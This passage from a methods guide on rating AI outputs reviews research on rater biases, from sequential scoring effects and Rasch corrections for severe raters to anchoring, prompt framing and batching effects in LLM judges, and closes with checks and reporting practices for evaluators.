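Here r is the item's rank among the first t items, counted from the worst, and scores run from 0 to 1. The first item always gets about 1/2, however good it is. The second gets about 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. Wang and Pananjady prove that this strategy minimizes the squared error for a rater who is estimating each item's final rank and considers every order equally likely, so even a careful rater can show this kind of bias.

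In one study, online workers saw circles of different sizes one at a time and judged which tenth of the whole set each belonged to. They could not change earlier answers. In the first experiment, 240 workers judged five circles in every possible order. When they came later, the two smallest circles got lower scores and the largest got somewhat higher scores. The workers seem to have avoided extreme scores at the start.

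In the second experiment, 50 workers judged ten circles. Five large circles averaged 8.99 out of 10 when they followed five small ones, but only 6.78 when they followed the same five large ones. In the third, 100 workers judged five circles. For half of them, the smallest came first and the second smallest came last, after three larger ones. Only 10 of these 50 workers scored the last circle above the first. Of the 25 who remembered that the last circle was larger, 16 did not score it higher. The formula predicts this error, because it gives the first circle 1/2 and the last 2/6.

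The correction reverses the formula. For each score in turn, an algorithm finds the rank r that makes r/(t + 1) closest to the score, then inserts the item at that place among the earlier ones. Suppose outputs P, Q, R, S and T have true ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, as in the third experiment, and the scores contain no noise:

| Output | Score | Estimated rank so far | Order after insertion, worst to best |
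|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 1 of 1 | P |
| Q | 0.67 | 2 of 2 | P, Q |
| R | 0.75 | 3 of 3 | P, Q, R |
| S | 0.80 | 4 of 4 | P, Q, R, S |
| T | 0.33 | 2 of 5 | P, T, Q, R, S |

The algorithm correctly ranks T above P, whereas sorting by the raw scores would put T last. Wang and Pananjady also show that, under their model, the average error of the corrected ranking is proportional to the noise, and no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

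The correction can make the ranking worse if the rater already knows the scale. Suppose she scores three outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 by a fixed standard. The algorithm ignores how high the first score is, since there is nothing to compare it with. It places the second output above the first, because 0.8 is closer to 2/3 than to 1/3, and the third above both, which reverses the true ranking.

To allow for experience, Wang and Pananjady replace t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1, where the prior size n₀ is the number of items the rater is treated as having already seen. With n₀ = 10, the algorithm leaves the three outputs in the order of their scores. The correction shrinks as n₀ grows. On the circle data, the results depended heavily on n₀. In the first experiment, the algorithm overcorrected and did worse than the raw scores, especially with a small n₀. In the second, it did better than the raw scores with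 an n₀ of 5 or 10 but had high error with an n₀ of 0. In the third, it did better than the raw scores with various values of n₀.

An evaluator could choose n₀ by planting outputs of known quality and checking which value recovers their order. Even then, the algorithm returns a ranking that doesn't show how far apart the outputs are in quality, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate a batch's mean or judge whether the worst output is a failure. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as an auxiliary tool. Somebody should reread any output whose rank changes a lot after correction.

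### Correcting for severe and lenient raters

Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can also separate an output's quality from the severity of its raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a version called the many-facet Rasch model. It describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, such as 5 and 6:

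log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower score) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here, θ is the output's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty (high if good scores on that criterion are rare), ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is the threshold for moving from the lower score to the higher one. If θ is 1 and both δ and τ are 0, a rater choosing between these two scores picks the higher one 73% of the time if their severity is 0, and 50% of the time if it is 1.

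Each rater has her own thresholds, which show how she uses the scale. A rater who avoids extreme scores gives a 7 only to a very good output and a 1 only to a very poor one, so her thresholds are far apart. Comparing only the raters' average scores would not show this habit.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had published. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, several language models and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

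The correction changed the ranking. By raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the language models, followed by one trained on summaries from the same news sites. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. One of these two models had received many of its scores from severe raters.

This ranking may not be right. The researchers fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a version that included the source. Each fit may set its own zero point, so some of the change could come from differences between the scales instead of from the raters. Many summaries also had only one rater. The researchers call their results a proof of concept.

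The correction works only if raters score some of the same outputs. If one person scores all of model X's outputs and another scores all of model Y's, a low average for X could be due to a weak model or a severe rater, and the equation can't separate the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough shared outputs to connect every rater to the rest.

The standard model also has no term for the order in which a rater sees the outputs. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds a term that makes a rater's severity depend on the quality of the item she rated just before. A positive coefficient means she is harsher after a good item (contrast), and a negative one means she is more lenient (assimilation). Each rater has her own coefficient, so one panel can contain both tendencies. The extended model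 also lets raters become better or worse at telling items apart during a session, through practice or fatigue. An evaluator can fit it only if the software recorded the order in which each rater saw the outputs.

She should then check how well the model fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits Rasch models to ratings of summaries, reports the gaps between predicted and actual scores, whether the estimates distinguish the summaries precisely enough, and whether raters used every point on the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, also check that the thresholds rise from each score to the next. When they had nine language models rate hate speech, the models agreed well on a question about violence even though its thresholds were out of order, so a check of agreement alone would have missed that the scale did not work.

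Neither correction can remove a bias that all the raters share. In the Rasch equation, only the difference θ − ρ affects the scores, and it stays the same if every rater's severity and every output's quality rise by the same amount. A severe panel therefore lowers the scores in the same way as weaker outputs would. If all raters give a batch's failure triple weight, the equation produces a lower estimate of the batch's quality. The sequential correction assumes the rater's comparisons are correct apart from noise, so an output that looks better than it is because of a coloured border will keep its place.

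Outside information can help measure some of the bias. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the scores of reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and measured the language models' severity against them. An evaluator can similarly include reference outputs to compare this month's panel with last month's. The reference scores carry the biases of whoever set them, so errors the evaluator planted herself are a stronger check.

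### What to report

- The target quantity, the definition of a failure, and the exact instructions, questions and answer options.
- How the evaluator selected the outputs, how many each batch contained, and a screenshot of the page that shows the layout and any highlighting.
- How many people rated items and how many rated batches, how the evaluator recruited and trained them, and how many outputs the raters had in common.
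- How the software chose the order of outputs and batches, and whether raters could revise their scores.
- Each model's mean item rating, share of failures with its interval, and worst output, beside the overall rating.
- The slopes for the mean, best and worst outputs in the calibration experiment, with intervals, and the effects of wording and highlighting even if they were not significant.
- The random effects in the analysis, the estimated variation between raters and between batches, and the smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting.
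- Raw and corrected rankings side by side, with the prior size or the checks of model fit.
- Which raters or ratings the evaluator excluded and why, and whether anyone saw results before data collection ended.
- The individual ratings, without names but with a code for each rater and the position of each output, so that others can test for biases the evaluator did not consider.

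## Using a language model as the judge

A judge model, which rates outputs in place of people, doesn't get tired. Unlike a human rater, it also starts each new prompt with no memory of the last one. But scores and neighbouring outputs shown in the same prompt can shift its ratings too.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

Some systems send an output back for revision if it scores too low, and then show the judge the old score next to the new version. To test whether the old score matters, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. The texts were answers to tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Each model saw them under three conditions:

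- no information about earlier attempts
- a note that the answer was a revision
- the note, an attempt number and a "prior score" below 4

The researchers drew the prior scores at random, so the scores contained no information about the answers. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
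| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

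The first five models gave clearly lower scores, while the shifts for the last three were tiny. Neither of the two increases in pass rate was distinguishable from zero.

The second condition shows how much of the shift comes from the revision note. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no information, 4.80 with the note and 4.36 with everything, so the note accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop. The other 0.44 can't be attributed to the prior score alone, because the third condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout. Separating these effects would require a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number, which the study did not include.

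If the prior score is an anchor, a lower one should pull the rating down further. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, and its average fell from 4.25 to 3.82 when the prior scores averaged about 2.5. Both figures fit a weighted average in which the prior score has roughly a quarter of the weight. But on the creative writing task, the first digit of the score was almost always 4 whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, though the digits after the decimal point could still have varied.

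Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the information had mixed results. On the summary, the score dropped by 0.46 points with a warning to disregard prior scores and revision notes, and by 0.43 without it. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 classified 219 messages from a company's compliance system. Showing a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was shown. Leaving earlier scores and labels out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

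### Telling the judge how many errors to find

Asking a model to count errors doesn't prevent anchoring if the prompt suggests a number. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 essay passages, each with three to seven known language errors. One prompt stated an exact error count that was two too low, and another stated one that was two too high.

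Changing the number of errors stated in the prompt by four changed the number that four GPT and Claude models reported by 3.3 to 3.7 on average. Two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they weren't more accurate, since they reported two to three errors too few under every prompt. In one case, GPT-4o found one real error in a passage that had four. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more.

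Yang can't tell whether the models were anchoring or following an instruction that stated the number as a fact. Either way, the models' count is useless as a measurement. Even the correct number distorts an evaluation. Stating it in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the true count from 0.58 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at about 0.20. An evaluator should therefore keep expected counts out of the prompt, ask where each error is and check the locations.

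### Several criteria in one prompt

A language model's scores for different criteria can follow each other closely. An early study, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), had GPT-4 score news summaries on four qualities in one response. The correlation between its scores for coherence (how well the sentences work together) and consistency (whether the facts match the article) was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Averaging GPT-4's two scores would have counted almost the same judgement twice.

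GPT-4 might also have confused the two qualities in separate prompts, so the comparison with humans doesn't prove that the shared prompt caused this. A second experiment tested the effect of order directly. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' scores when coherence came first, and 0.368 when it came fourth.

Both models are now outdated, but combining criteria can still cause problems. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of its two judge models, Qwen2.5-3B, also became more likely to mark criteria as met. The effects on the larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, were smaller.

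### Several outputs in one prompt

Rating several outputs together can make a model's scores more informative. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five planned levels of quality, then had a separate run of the same model rate them from 1 to 5. On a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", ratings missed the planned level by 0.75 points on average when each application had its own prompt, and by 0.51 when five shared one. The ratings also spread further across the scale when applications shared a prompt. Because the same model wrote and rated the applications, part of the improvement may come from ratings that more closely matched the model's own standard for a weak application.

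Earlier items in a conversation can also affect a model's judgments. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use. The models answered either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers about other items. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Answers shifted more than twice as much on items where a model had been most uncertain in fresh conversations as on items it had always answered the same way. Five earlier turns had about as much effect as 50.

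Temkit concludes that a history of mostly "no" answers makes "no" more likely, but this is doubtful. In a follow-up on code review, such histories shifted two models' answers by 36 to 39 percentage points. In fresh conversations, those models gave "yes" a probability of only about 14%, so "no" could have risen by at most about 14 points. Their probability of answering "yes" rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier turns change verdicts, but not that verdicts follow the majority. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item, which removes the influence in either direction.

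In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25. Sorting the items into new batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. For example, one model marked a student's answer correct when judging it alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, altered at most 4 to 8% of decisions, depending on the model and task.

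Agreement with human labels hardly changed, because the models made different mistakes in different batches. For two sets of yes-or-no decisions:

share of decisions that differ = error rate 1 + error rate 2 − 2 × share of items wrong in both

If the two sets of decisions are each wrong on 25% of items, but only 18% of items are wrong in both, then the sets have the same accuracy but differ on 14% of items. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this difference.

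The effect was smaller for four larger models, which changed 6 to 15% of decisions, and for star ratings of reviews, where the five small models changed only 3 to 4%. Replacing only the earlier verdicts in a response changed 7 to 23% of decisions on the two harder tasks. Replacing only the other items' texts changed 9 to 26%, so hiding the model's earlier scores would not be enough to remove the effect.

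Repeating the judgments doesn't solve the problem either. When Xie and Alanwar ran every batch in nine different orders and took the majority vote, 52 to 60% of the differences between batches remained. A majority vote over 15 random batches disagreed with the single-item decision on 8 to 18% of items. When the two disagreed, the majority vote matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

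These findings are compatible with the better ratings of job applications. Other outputs in the prompt give a model something to compare each output with, as the side-by-side display did for people rating stories. This can improve ratings on average, but the standard changes with the outputs in the prompt. A shared prompt is therefore better for ranking the outputs within it, and separate prompts are better for deciding whether each output passes. If an evaluator rates model X's outputs in one prompt and model Y's in another, the two models' scores may not be comparable.

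Separate prompts need not cost much more than a batch, because many providers charge less for instructions they have stored from an earlier request. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for), each output takes 200, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. Rating an output in a separate prompt then costs the same as 300 full-price tokens, compared with 240 per output in a batch of 25 without stored instructions. Without the discount, a separate prompt would cost the same as 1,200.

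### Checking a judge against biased people

Choosing a judge model by its agreement with human ratings goes wrong if those ratings have the bias the evaluator wants to avoid. Suppose the evaluator wants each batch's mean score, but a human panel gives the failure in batch A triple weight, scoring A at 4.58 and B at 5.0. One judge model weights all outputs equally and scores A at 5.3, which puts A above B. Another model triples the failure's weight and matches the panel's scores exactly. An evaluator who selects by agreement will choose the biased model, and may then take its agreement as evidence that the panel was right.

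Human ratings can also favour the wrong judge because of their answer format, as Guerdan and colleagues found with forced choices.

Rilke and Sliwka show that the standard of comparison can determine whether a model's ratings look lenient. They asked GPT-5-mini to sort chief executives of large American companies into five equal groups by performance. When it rated them one at a time, it put only 0.2% in the bottom fifth. Managers also rarely give their employees the lowest ratings, so comparing the model with typical human raters would make its leniency look normal.

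In another task, the true answers were available. Workers had typed text from 100 images, and raters saw a worker's result on ten of them before estimating the total. Human raters gave estimates almost 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the rating determined the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini's estimates did not rise in this way, and its average error was about 9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one. If the human ratings had been the standard, the absence of this rise would have counted as an error. However, estimating a total from a sample is a much narrower task than judging an essay, so this doesn't show that models rate essays better than people do.

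Some faults in a model judge can be detected without human ratings. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that four small models rated 45 to 67% of search results as more relevant than human assessors had. That difference alone doesn't establish whether the models or the assessors were wrong. But the four models also tended to give passages lower ratings after another model had shortened them and judged that their meaning was unchanged. If the meaning was the same, the four models were responding to length.

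### When to use a judge model

A judge model is the better choice for a large batch when the evaluator can define the criterion precisely and verify some of the answers. She can have the model rate each output in a separate prompt, then calculate the mean or the share of failures herself. Human raters are better when the evaluation is meant to measure their own preferences or their memory of a conversation.

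None of these experiments asked a model for a single overall rating of a batch, so they don't show whether it would give the worst output extra weight. An evaluator who wants such a rating should first run the calibration experiment on the judge model. For item ratings, she needs other checks:

- Read the full prompt that the software sends, and remove earlier scores, attempt numbers, revision notes and expected error counts.
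- Plant errors in known places, and check whether the judge finds those errors rather than only the right number.
- Rate a sample of outputs alone and, if the study will use shared prompts, in two different random batches. Report how many decisions change, next to the number that change when only the instruction's wording does.
- Include confident verdicts in that sample. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, 6 to 21% of the decisions that models had been sure about on the two harder tasks still changed between batches.
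- Compare the judge with people who rated single outputs in random order without seeing earlier scores, and use the planted errors to help decide who is right when they disagree.
- Record the exact model version and repeat the checks when it changes, because the shifts differed widely even between models from the same developer.
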